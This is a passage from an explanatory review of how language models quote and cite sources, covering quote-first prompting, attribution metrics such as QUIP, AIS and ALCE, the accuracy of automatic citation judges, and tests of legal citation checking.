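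These gains may be somewhat inflated. The researchers ran the original prompt three times and the new one once, and they measured the gains from the first original run, which was the lowest of the three for several models. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2% with the original prompt. Measured from each model's three-run average, the share of all claims fully supported rose by a mean of about 7 points rather than 9.

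The questions also favoured the models, because each came from a subsection known to contain the answer, and real questions often have no such subsection. The measured level of support depended on the judge. Under Grok 4.3, the strictest of three judges, the share of quoted claims that were fully supported fell to 64% for GPT-5.4 and 30% for Claude Opus 5, although the gap between the models barely changed. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims by hand, and each agreed with the main judge about 90% of the time.

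A thin quote in a cite-after system mostly inconveniences the reader, who has to open the guideline to check the 12-week figure. But if the answering step in a quote-first system sees only the extracted quotes, it could supply that figure only from memory.

### Choosing quotes before there is an answer

The misquotation rates so far all come from cite-after systems, and comparable rates for quote-first systems are scarce. Either order could plausibly produce more errors. A model that writes its claim first may alter the quote to fit, but it can also use the claim to work out which details the quote must cover.

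Extraction tasks, where the model only has to find and copy text, are closer to quote-first. *RA-MTR* (2025) is about finding an inspirational quotation to suit a user's passage. In one example, the passage mentions "sweet dewdrops" and the source, a poem by George Herbert, has "Sweet dews". Llama-3 8B put "Sweet dewdrops" in its supposed quotation. One example isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows that words from elsewhere in the prompt can end up in a quote even when there is no answer yet.

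*ACL-Verbatim* measured how well language models choose text to quote, not how accurately they copy it. Four models received 100 pairs of a search query and a passage from a research paper, and had to copy out the useful text or return nothing. Researchers had marked useful text in 47 of the passages and found none in the other 53.

The researchers had marked only 30% to 45% of the words the models extracted. One query was about how many training examples remained after downsampling (discarding some of the data) in work on detecting hate speech. A retrieved passage contained many statistics about a hate speech dataset but never mentioned downsampling. Several systems extracted text from it anyway, and a reader or a model writing the answer could easily mistake those statistics for the answer.

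The models also cut useful passages short. With the default prompt, they fully covered 15% to 44% of the marked spans, depending on the model. The prompt that asks for whole passages raised this to 45% to 59% for the three models tested with it, but they also copied more irrelevant text. Designers face the same trade-off with "short" and "every point" in the clinical prompt. A small classifier that the researchers trained for the task, with 150 million parameters, was more selective. Of the words it chose, 65% were marked, but it found fewer of the useful words than most of the language models did.

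These figures depend heavily on what the researchers considered useful. The researchers cut one description of an algorithm from 4,700 characters to a single sentence of 92, and another reader could reasonably have kept more. The test has only 20 distinct queries, and the researchers did not measure how much different people agreed on what was useful.

### Quoting from memory

Some methods prompt the model for quotes without giving it a source text. The quotes then come from the model's parametric memory, so nobody can check them against the prompt.

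Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, introduced a measure for this called the QUIP score, short for Quoted Information Precision. It takes every run of 25 characters in the model's output and counts how many occur in a chosen collection, such as Wikipedia:

QUIP = 25-character runs found in the collection / all 25-character runs in the output

"In 1931 the Chrysler Building in New York took the record" contains 33 such runs, and seven of them include the wrong digit. If the Eiffel Tower passage were the whole collection, the score would be 26/33, or 79%. The same error in the middle of the sentence would affect up to 25 runs and give a much lower score. QUIP therefore measures how much text is copied, and is a poor guide to whether the important words are right.

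The score tracks accuracy on average. In a manual check of 200 answers, 20% of those scoring below 0.25 contained a hallucination, compared with 6% of those scoring above 0.75. Ordinary text from a broad web collection scored about 17% against Wikipedia, so a low score doesn't indicate deliberate quotation.

"According to" prompting adds an instruction such as "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia". On questions people had typed into Google, this raised ChatGPT's QUIP score from 32.8% to 37.0% and its accuracy from 32.9% to 33.9%. Telling it to use Reddit lowered the QUIP score to 26.5%, so the model was responding to the named source, not just to a longer prompt.

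Asking for a direct quotation worked less well. A prompt ending "Here's a direct quote:" raised the QUIP score by one point but cut accuracy to 27.6%. In another test, GPT-J, a small model, wrongly completed Smokey Bear's slogan as "Only you can remember". The Wikipedia prompt made its explanation more like Wikipedia but didn't correct the answer. For short questions the models gave the answer before the explanation that QUIP measured, so these experiments don't test whether recalling a passage first would help.

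Training raises the amount of quotation much further. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) presents Quote-Tuning, in which a model writes several answers to each question and a program ranks them by QUIP score. The program then pairs an answer that quotes more with one of similar length that quotes less, and further training makes the model favour the first. Llama 2 7B Chat's score on the Google questions rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. The base version's score on continuing Wikipedia passages rose from 25.7% to 59.2%.

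In a favorable example, the original model was asked who had won the most Most Valuable Player awards in the NBA and named LeBron James with four, even though it credited Bill Russell with five. After tuning, it named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar with six, and the QUIP score rose from 3.9% to 60.6%. Across TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, although slightly fewer were informative. The QUIP score doesn't distinguish one long quotation from many short phrases, which are less useful to someone checking the answer.

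Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-of-Quote Prompting Improves Factuality and Attribution in Multi-Hop and Medical Reasoning*, place quotes before the final answer. Their method breaks a hard question into smaller ones, has the model write a supporting quote for each from memory, and continues only the lines of reasoning with the best quotes. They report better factuality and attribution than with standard prompts on five sets of questions. However, the model doesn't copy the quotes from a source, so it can invent them. An invented quote can shape the answer just as a genuine one can, so better answers may only mean that writing out relevant facts helps the model reason.

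Recent models still often get details wrong when they cite sources from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), five models first released that year, working without web search, fabricated the reference in 35.3% of responses and got every checked detail right in 31.8%. These figures are for references, so they don't transfer directly to quotations, but a reader needs a correct reference to check a quote that a model recalls from memory.

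Strict matching can also understate what a model remembers. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that Llama 2 70B had a probability of only 0.0007 of continuing a passage from Virginia Woolf's *Orlando* word for word. Allowing up to five small edits raised the probability to 0.41, and the differences were in punctuation. The looser figure is arguably the relevant one for copyright, but loose matching needs more care when the quote serves as evidence, because five edits are also enough to change 1930 to 1931.

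### From quotation to paraphrase

A system can leave the quotes in its answer or rewrite them into smoother prose. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, compared five degrees of rewriting, from least to most. The first is a list of snippets from the sources. A quoted answer joins word-for-word quotes with a few linking words. A paraphrased answer rewords the quotes but keeps all their information. An entailed answer may also drop information or combine steps of reasoning. An abstractive answer may add claims that no quote supports.

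In the Chrysler example, a quoted answer might be "The Chrysler Building 'took the record' in 1930." A paraphrase could use "became the tallest", and the reader would have to check that this means the same thing. An abstractive answer could add that the Empire State Building overtook it a year later, which is true but isn't in the passage.

People rated answers to web searches, requests for simpler language, multi-step reasoning questions, and medical questions. As answers moved away from quotation, their perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200%, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50% and checking a citation took up to three times as long. Google Gemini's cited answers, which the study tested alongside its own systems, were useful to readers, but only 15.0% of their sentences had proper citations.

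The more heavily rewritten versions also came from a quote-first process. GPT-4 first wrote the quoted answer from retrieved snippets, with 82% of its words inside quotations. It then wrote the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions using only that answer and the question. This is close to an evidence bottleneck, but proper citation still declined as the model rewrote more freely.

Some of that decline was deliberate, because the abstractive prompt asked for additional information. Worledge and colleagues describe the citations in all these versions as both corroborative and contributive. The quotes were in the prompt for each rewrite, but GPT-4 chose which ones to cite for each sentence only after writing it, so the quote beside a sentence may not be the one that led to it.

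## How do attribution datasets measure whether a citation supports a claim?

A support rate depends on who judged the citations and how much evidence they required. In the clinical guideline study, for example, a stricter judge gave lower rates for the same answers. Most citation studies take their definition of sufficient evidence from one human standard and use a program to judge the citations.

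### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) introduced a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A sentence s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary listener would agree with the statement "According to P, s". Suppose P gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968. The sentence "Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out" is then attributable to P, even though the listener has to do the subtraction. AIS deliberately does not assess whether P is correct.

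Many sentences mean little by themselves, so raters apply the AIS test to what a sentence means in context. If a chatbot replies "He was 25 years old", a rater has to work out from the conversation who "he" is and what happened when he was 25. Raters first read the reply without the source and decide whether they can tell what it means. If they can, they see the source and judge whether it supports everything in the reply. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source during the first step, because otherwise raters were too forgiving of vague replies.

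Five trained annotators judged each item, and the majority judgment was final. Across four sets of model outputs, pairs of annotators agreed on whether an output was supported 88% to 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.69 and 0.79.

Agreement with experts was lower. Two of the researchers acted as the experts and judged 50 items from each of two tasks. The annotators' alpha against them was 0.61 for summaries and 0.54 for conversational answers. When they disagreed, the experts were usually stricter, often about names. For example, the annotators accepted one answer's claim that John Mayer had created a charity, but the experts did not, because the matching sentence in the source called him only "mayer".

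Text written by people can also fail the test. The annotators found full support for only 54% of the understandable reference summaries in a news dataset, where the summaries came from journalists' own bullet points. They found full support for 99% of the summaries from a program that copied sentences from the article.

### Replacing the raters with a model

Even practised annotators needed over a minute for each conversational answer and more than four minutes for each summary. AutoAIS replaces them with an entailment model. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, applied it to systems that return a short answer and a pointer to one paragraph:

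AutoAIS = (number of answers that the model classifies as attributable to their paragraph) / (number of answers)

They kept human ratings as the gold standard and recommended AutoAIS during development. *RARR* (2022), which describes a method for revising a model's text to fit sources, reports a correlation of 0.74 between human and automatic scores. The automatic judge tended to accept sentences that people had rejected.

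Slobodkin and colleagues compared the judgments of two entailment models with their own human labels. The older model, TRUE, matched the labels more closely than its successor, TrueTeacher.

### Citation recall and precision

AutoAIS in this form handles one source per answer. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to longer answers in which each sentence can cite several passages. Its benchmark, ALCE, contains 3,000 questions, mostly tests cite-after systems, and uses TRUE as the judge.

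Let s be a sentence, C the set of passages it cites, and φ(text, s) the judge's output, which is 1 if the text entails s and 0 if not. Citation recall is a property of the sentence:

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(all of C together, s) = 1; otherwise 0

Citation precision is a property of each citation c. A citation is "irrelevant" if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it:

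c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

The answer's recall is the average over its sentences, and its precision is the average over its citations.

Here is an invented example with three very short passages:

- Passage A: In 1930 the Chrysler Building in New York took the height record from the Eiffel Tower.
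- Passage B: The Chrysler Building stands in New York.
- Passage C: Workers completed the Eiffel Tower in March 1889.

| Sentence in the answer | Cites | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Chrysler Building in New York took the height record from the Eiffel Tower in 1930. | A, B | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| 2. The Eiffel Tower, completed in 1889, had held the record for four decades. | C | 0 | C: 0 |
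| 3. The Empire State Building overtook the Chrysler Building in 1931. | nothing | 0 | no citations |

Passage A fully supports the first sentence. Passage B doesn't fully support it alone and isn't needed alongside A, so B is irrelevant. Passage C doesn't mention the record, so the second sentence and its citation both fail. The third sentence is true but gets 0 because it has no citation. Recall is 1/3 (one sentence of three), and precision is 1/3 (one citation of three).

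Deleting the third sentence would raise only recall, to 1/2, while deleting the citation to C would raise only precision, also to 1/2. If passage B had also fully supported the claim on its own, its citation would have scored 1, because Gao and colleagues did not want to penalise a writer for backing an important claim with two sources.

Studies often combine citation recall and precision into F1, their harmonic mean, which can hide differences between systems. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares two ways of adding citations to answers by Llama-3.1-70B. When Llama added its own citations, recall was 61.4% and precision 58.1%. When a much smaller model, trained for the task, added them afterwards, recall was 54.8% and precision 65.9%. The F1 scores were nearly identical, at 59.7% and 59.8%, but the first system is better for readers who care more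 about having every sentence backed than about avoiding useless citations.

An answer can score high on both citation recall and citation precision without being good. Gao and colleagues tried returning the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and citing that result. Recall and precision were both 98.7%, but the text contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. ALCE reports correctness separately for this reason.

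### What the datasets label

ALCE has no human labels for individual citations, so researchers need other data to train or test a judge. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue et al., 2023) introduced AttrScore and a set of labelled statements from a search engine to test it. *HAGRID* (Kamalloo et al., 2023) and *ExpertQA* (Malaviya et al., 2023) collected labels on longer answers. *AttributionBench* (Li et al., 2024) then merged data from all three with four other datasets.

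| Dataset | What people judged | Who judged | Unit | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore's search test set | 242 examples from New Bing | The researchers | A statement and one reference | Attributable, extrapolatory, contradictory |
| HAGRID | 1,911 answers by GPT-3.5 | Four hired annotators | A sentence, then the whole answer | Attributable or not |
| ExpertQA | Answers to 2,177 questions, from six systems | The experts who wrote the questions | A sentence | Complete, partial, missing |
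| AttributionBench | About 17,800 items from seven datasets | Mostly the original annotators | A claim and all its evidence | Attributable or not |

The first three use cite-after systems. HAGRID calls its evidence "quotes", but these are whole Wikipedia passages the researchers gave to the model, not words the model copied.

AttrScore labels a failed citation "extrapolatory" if the reference doesn't contain enough information and "contradictory" if the reference conflicts with the statement. In one contradictory example, New Bing put German unemployment in 2020 at 4.31% and cited a page that gave 3.81%. A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish between the two failures, though a contradictory reference is much worse for a reader who trusts the citation.

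In HAGRID, an answer counts as attributable only if all its sentences do, and 71% of answers in the development set met that standard. Kamalloo and colleagues give no figure for agreement between annotators, and at least one of the labels is debatable. One answer marked as attributable described *Patternmaster* as the first instalment in Octavia Butler's Patternist series. The cited passage calls it the first novel, but adds that it became the last instalment in the series' internal chronology.

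ExpertQA has the best-qualified judges, because people with training and at least three years' experience in a field assessed answers to their own questions. They found incomplete support for about 35% of claims in medicine and 31% in law. Malaviya and colleagues checked the labels for 60 questions in each of two fields they knew well. They agreed with more than 85% of the labels for most of the properties rated.

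### One answer, several scores

These datasets use different units and labels, so their support rates aren't comparable. The Chrysler answer shows how much this matters. The text of the answer is the same in every row below:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer passes or fails | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Each sentence passes or fails (ALCE's recall) | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Each sentence, with half credit for partial support | 1.5 of 3 | 50% |
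| Each claim, with the second sentence split in two | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Each claim, with the first sentence split as well | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Each sentence, with a longer passage C | 2 of 3 | 67% |

Splitting the second sentence helps its score because passage C does establish that workers completed the tower in 1889. Splitting the first sentence adds another easily supported claim, that the Chrysler Building is in New York. A system can therefore raise its claim-level score by writing more simple facts, and a researcher can raise it by splitting sentences more finely.

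In the last row, passage C also includes the next line of the source, which says the tower was the world's tallest structure for four decades. A longer cited passage is more likely to support the claim, but it is also harder to check. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) argues that document-level labels are not useful to people, and instead labels each sentence of the source for whether it supports the answer.

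Precision also depends on how partial support is scored. Passage B supports a little of the first sentence, but TRUE can only output yes or no, so B gets 0. In their human evaluation, Gao and colleagues counted a partly supporting citation as precise if the sentence as a whole had support. That rule gives B a 1 and raises the answer's precision from 1/3 to 2/3. They also describe a third rule, from Liu, Zhang and Liang's audit of search engines, which counts partial support only if no single citation fully supports the sentence. Passage A fully supports it, so B gets 0 again.

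The choice of scoring rule can change how systems rank. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scores the same outputs by ALCE's rule and by its own metric. In one comparison of seven prompted models, GPT-3.5 had the lowest precision under ALCE's rule (39.5%, about 16 points below the next model) but the fourth highest under the paper's own metric (72.3%). Its recall was similar under both (23.7% and 26.1%).

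### How accurate are automatic judges?

An automatic judge can give a system a nearly correct overall score while misjudging many individual citations, because false acceptances and false rejections cancel out. On one set of questions in ALCE, ChatGPT's citation recall was 75.3% according to the automatic judge and 74.7% according to human raters. But the judge agreed with the raters on only 85.1% of individual recall verdicts and 77.6% of precision verdicts. It was worst at spotting irrelevant citations, and the raters disagreed with about a third of those it flagged.

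The judge's errors no longer cancel out when a system uses the judge to choose its output. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. This raised the automatic score by 8.6 points and the human score by 4.6. The citations improved, but nearly half of the apparent gain came from picking answers that the judge overrated.

Li and colleagues tested judges item by item. Half their test items are attributable, so guessing would score about 50%. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The best judges they trained scored 78.5% on datasets included in the training data and 84.2% on datasets that weren't. GPT-4, which had no extra training but reasoned before giving its verdict, scored 73.3% and 78.9%. No judge scored above 61.8% on ExpertQA's claims.

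Judges also err in different directions. On those ExpertQA claims, TRUE wrongly rejected 27% of items and wrongly accepted 18%, while GPT-4 with reasoning wrongly rejected 14% and wrongly accepted 26%. Swapping one judge for another of similar accuracy could therefore change the measured support rate by about 20 points on difficult material.

Li and colleagues examined 321 errors by GPT-3.5. In 66% of them, the model mishandled a detail. For example, it treated a statement that a man "fell out of favor with the regime" as support for the claim that he became a traitor. Another 27% arose because the annotators had seen the whole web page, while the model had only a snippet.

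Some of these errors are arguably labeling mistakes or cases with no clear answer. In one source, "Pickler" wins a season of *Dancing with the Stars*, and the claim names Kellie Pickler. The annotators marked it as not attributable because the surname is ambiguous. The AIS annotators had been more lenient about "mayer", although that source did give his full name elsewhere. Another claim is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. The snippet puts Ireland's last appearance 24 years before 2026, which gives 2002, and the AIS standard allows that kind of subtraction. Li and colleagues consider it impossible to conclude the claim from the snippet, but the only information missing is the name of the competition.

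GPT-4 also missed small numerical differences. It accepted an average Amazon salary of $131,930 when the source gave $132,147. On AttrScore's search examples, it chose the right label about 85% of the time, but its F1 for contradictions was only 45%. New Bing, which generated the answers in those examples, ran on GPT-4, so the model was partly evaluating its own output.

These judges are all from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges seem to perform better on some material, as the main judge in the clinical study did, but results from law are less encouraging.

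### Real cases, wrong pages

Lawyers in the United States often cite a case and the page that supports their point. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took about 2,750 citations from court opinions and legal briefs and altered them in three ways. The easiest change replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. A harder change, used only for opinions, substituted another case cited in the same document. The hardest kept the case and changed only the page. Fourteen model configurations received the legal passage and the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if there was no page number, and judged whether the citation supported the point. People wrote all the original citations, so the test measures how well models judge citations, not how well they produce them through quote-first or cite-after generation.

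The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

One opinion quotes the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context" and cites page 364 of a case about a Trump casino. Verma changed this to page 371, which is about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and explained that the page "explicitly says" that one must consider a misrepresentation in its context, though the page contains no such statement. In roughly two-thirds of the missed errors, the rationale similarly claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something absent from it. A reader who checks only the model's explanation would become more confident in the bad citation.

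Most of the wrong-page examples include a verbatim quotation. Among those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. A string search would have flagged nearly all of these with very little compute, so it makes more sense to use one than to ask a language model whether the words are on the page. However, it would also flag some valid citations, such as those whose quotation continues onto the next page.

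Verma instead tried a stricter prompt. It told the model to check that quoted words appear in the text, to judge the specific page and not the general topic, and not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless it does. These are some of the results for court opinions:

| Model | Wrong pages caught | With stricter prompt | Valid citations flagged | With stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
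| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 68.8% | 11.6% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 73.2% | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 67.7% | 11.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 77.9% | 11.9% | 36.4% |

Across all fourteen configurations, models given the stricter prompt caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages in opinions and 7 to 36 points more in briefs. False alarms rose by 1 to 25 points. Verma concludes that the prompt made models more sceptical overall but not more selective. Li and colleagues had found much the same with GPT-3.5, where stricter instructions mainly replaced false acceptances with false rejections.

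That conclusion fits Gemini 2.5 Flash but seems too harsh for most of the others. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages, while its false alarm rate rose by one point. On court opinions, thirteen of the fourteen configurations got better at telling wrong pages from valid citations, as measured by the gap between the shares of each that they flagged, though they started from a low base.

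The true detection rates may be slightly higher than reported, because a changed page can still support the point by chance. Three legal analysts checked a sample of 23 citations from opinions and 23 from briefs, and agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Legal support is also harder to judge than most kinds of support, since it can rest on analogy. All the models tested now have successors.

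### Support without use

Even a perfect judge of whether a citation supports an answer could not tell whether the answer came from the cited text. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions without documents, then used search to attach the best-matching passage to each sentence. Citation recall was 26.7% on a set of ambiguous factual questions, compared with 73.6% when the passages were in the prompt. Rashkin and colleagues ran a similar check on small models that had never seen the source document, and annotators still judged 22% to 25% of their understandable answers attributable to it.

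Despite these low rates, a support score can't reliably detect answers from memory. ChatGPT was nearly as accurate without documents as with them, giving 38.3% and 40.4% of the expected short answers. The answers without documents scored badly on citations partly because correct sentences often weren't similar enough to any retrieved passage for the search step to match them. A good search step finds a match for a well-known fact, so a post-rationalised citation can get full marks for both recall and precision.

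## Does quoting first make answers more accurate?

Quoting first could plausibly make answers more accurate or less accurate.

Quoting first could help because the relevant sentence in a long document may be far from where the model writes its answer, with a lot of similar text in between. Copying the sentence puts it next to the answer, without most of that similar text. Li, Verga and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *ALR2* by hiding two random codes, one for Alice and one for Bob, in up to 128,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. GPT-4 and two other models of the time could mostly report either code at any length. When they had to join the two codes into one string, they did well on short texts but much worse on long ones. Telling a model to write down the relevant facts first made that drop much smaller.

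Quoting first could make answers less accurate because the model has to choose evidence before it has worked out the answer. Suppose a user asks how long the Eiffel Tower held the height record, and the model copies only the sentence saying the record ended in 1930. If the answering step sees only the quotes (an evidence bottleneck), it lacks the start date and has to abstain or rely on memory. Without a bottleneck, the model can go back to the source, but it may treat its quotes as complete and give a narrower answer than the source supports.

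### Writing line numbers first

The most recent evidence comes from *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (October 2026), which compares a prompt that asks only for an answer with one whose output format puts the line numbers of the evidence before the answer. This is the same order as quote-first prompting, but line numbers don't repeat the relevant text near the answer, so any improvement in accuracy presumably comes from looking for the evidence.

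The question about the vegan character and the brandade comes from the harder of the paper's two artificial tests, which hides one sentence, such as the one saying the character is vegan, in a long mixture of book text. It is a two-hop question because the model also has to know that brandade contains fish, whereas the one-hop version asks who cannot eat fish-based meals. The paper reports that the evidence prompt raised accuracy by 9 to 19 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and Gemini models on texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, but did not improve it for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

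The paper's scores for each length are less tidy than that. Over both kinds of question, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 9 points at 600,000 and 700,000 characters and 19 points at 900,000. These are the changes on two-hop questions for the eight proprietary models, averaged over every length the paper lists from 10,000 characters up:

| Model | Lengths | Average change, in points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
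| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | +15.1 | 0 to +25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | +14.2 | 0 to +31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | +7.8 | −6 to +25 |
| o3-mini | 12 | +3.1 | −13 to +19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | −1.3 | −19 to +25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15 | −4.6 | −19 to +6 |
| GPT-5 | 15 | −5.4 | −13 to +6 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | −22.5 | −44 to 0 |

GPT-OSS-120B did worse than gain nothing. On two-hop questions it lost between 12 and 44 points at every length up to 100,000 characters.

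The samples are small. At each length, the researchers used one book and 16 placements of the hidden sentence (two facts, each in two wordings, at four depths), so one answer changes a score in the table by about 6 points. A 9-point gain across both kinds of question means three more correct answers out of 32. The same two facts also recur at every length, so the results at different lengths are not independent. Still, on two-hop questions, Gemini 3 Flash did better with the evidence prompt at 13 of the 15 lengths and never did worse, which is hard to attribute to chance alone.

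Besides the line numbers, the two prompts differ in how much they let the model infer. The answer-only prompt allows "strong, logical inferences", while the evidence prompt instructs the model to use only information from the text and to write NA if the text doesn't contain the answer. A model that followed this strictly would write NA for the brandade question, because the text never mentions fish, and the test would mark it wrong. This difference probably lowers scores for the evidence prompt, so it may explain some of the losses, but it makes the gains more convincing.

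On the easier test, the evidence prompt had no measurable effect. The model had to find two invented facts among unrelated one-sentence facts and combine them. For example, one fact might name the company that launched a fitness band, and the other might say where that company is based. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 98% with either prompt at every length, so their accuracy had almost no room to improve.

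#### A closer match between prompts

The paper's best comparison is in an appendix. It uses questions that require facts from two to four news articles, hidden among 20 other articles. The two prompts share the same instructions and differ only in whether they ask for line numbers. (The paper describes this output as having "answer and lines fields", which leaves the order unclear.)

| Model | Questions | Correct, answer only | Correct, with line numbers | Correct, with all the evidence cited |
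|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 68% | 82% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 82% | 86% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 80% | 78% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 200 | 88% | 88.5% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 75% | 54% | 2% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 200 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 5.5% |

Only Sonnet 4.5 clearly benefits. GPT-5's score changes by just two questions and Gemini 3 Flash's by one. The two weakest open models lose 21 and 27 points, and the researchers suggest that these models struggle to answer and cite at the same time.

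The researchers repeated the test with search results in place of full articles. With only the top four results, each 256 tokens long, Sonnet's accuracy rose from 24% to 42% when it had to cite lines. It gained 6 to 24 points across all six sizes of search result, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed on average. Four results come to only about a thousand tokens, so the usual explanation, that citing lines helps a model find evidence in a very long text, isn't the main reason for Sonnet's gain here. The request for line numbers may make Sonnet search more carefully or give up less readily, but the scores don't distinguish between these.

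### Quotes from the model and quotes from an answer key

In the tests above, the model had to find its own evidence, but some of the largest gains in the older literature come from experiments that gave the answering model good evidence to start with.

Bezerra and Weigang, in *LLMQuoter*, describe a small model trained to extract quotes and pass them to a second model, which answers without the rest of the source. They report these accuracies on HotpotQA, a set of questions that mostly require combining two Wikipedia articles:

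| Answering model | Full text | Quotes only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 24.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3B | 57.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.8% | 88.5% |

However, the quotes in this test came from Gemini 1.5 Pro rather than the trained quoter, and the researchers had given Gemini both the question and the correct answer. The quotes therefore carry information about the answer that no working system would have. The trained quoter works without the answer, and when GPT-4 compared its quotes with Gemini's, the quoter scored 68% for recall and 71% for precision. Bezerra and Weigang did not measure how accurate the answers were with the trained quoter's quotes. Their table gives something like an upper limit on how well an evidence bottleneck could work with these models, and it suggests that weaker models could gain the most from a shorter text.

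*ALR2* is a fairer test because the model wrote its own quotes. The model was Command R, with 35 billion parameters, which is well behind current models. Li, Verga and colleagues compared direct answers with two prompts that ask for evidence first. One was based on Anthropic's advice to quote first, and the other asked for a list of relevant facts. They also trained two versions of the model, one to answer directly and one to list the supporting sentences and then answer. The source stayed in the prompt throughout. These are the shares of answers that matched the reference exactly, averaged over lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens:

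| | HotpotQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted: answer directly | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Prompted: quotes first | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Prompted: facts first | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Trained: answer directly | 68.3% | 64.2% |
| Trained: facts first | 76.7% | 72.1% |

Prompting for quotes made no difference on HotpotQA and lowered scores by 4 points on SQuAD, where one sentence is enough to answer each question. The number of sentences the model copied seems to matter. The facts-first prompt produced 7.5 sentences on average, compared with 2.2 for the quotes-first prompt. The larger number helped when a question required several sentences and hurt when it required one.

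Training helped on both sets of questions, and on HotpotQA the advantage grew from 4 points at 4,000 tokens to 18 at 128,000. This is consistent with the idea that writing out the evidence protects the model from distractors. But the facts-first version was also trained on gold labels, which are supporting sentences marked in the datasets, while the direct version learned only from questions and answers. Some of the advantage may come from learning which sentences matter, and might remain if the model stopped writing them out.

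Before training, 61% of the sentences the model listed as retrieved facts on HotpotQA did not match any sentence in the source. One question was what besides the Apple Remote can control a certain media program. The answer, keyboard function keys, is in the source, but the model missed that sentence. It invented the claim that the Siri Remote was also compatible with the program, and so it answered "Siri Remote". Training cut the mismatch rate to 0.3% and raised the share of gold sentences the model found from 34% to 69%.

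The facts-first prompt raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 7 points, even though most of the "facts" the model wrote did not appear verbatim in the source. Many were probably shortened or reworded versions of real sentences, but the gain still can't have depended on verbatim quotation.

### Is it the quoting or the reasoning?

A model can do more computation when it writes something relevant before answering. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning first, allows this without quotes, so a gain from quoting could come from the extra computation rather than the quotes themselves.

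In the vegan and brandade test, a prompt that asked for up to three sentences of reasoning and then an answer, with no citations, beat the line-number prompt. Averaged across models, the gain was 8.5 points on one-hop questions and 27.2 on two-hop questions. GPT-OSS-120B gained 69 points on two-hop questions, so its poor results with line numbers don't mean that it couldn't find the sentence. A third prompt, which asked for reasoning, then line numbers, then the answer, beat line numbers alone by only 2.2 and 12.3 points. If the averages cover the same runs, adding citations to the reasoning lowered scores by about 15 points on two-hop questions. But the third prompt also told models to use only the text, which the reasoning-only prompt didn't, and that could account for much of the drop.

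In *Making Long-Context Language Models Better Multi-Hop Reasoners*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) added quotes to each step of the reasoning. The model followed each claim with a quote it chose and gave its final answer at the end, so each quote came after its claim but before the final answer. On three sets of questions, adding quotes changed ChatGPT's accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.2 points compared with plain reasoning, so nearly all of the gain over answering directly came from the reasoning.

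Claude Instant, an older Anthropic model, seemed to benefit much more, with gains of 4, 9 and 31 points over plain reasoning. The 31-point gain is misleading because plain reasoning had cut the model's HotpotQA score from 54% to 20%, and adding quotes brought it back only to 51%. Citing document numbers without copying any words beat quoting in all six comparisons of these two models. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of producing exact quotations, which is much easier for newer models.

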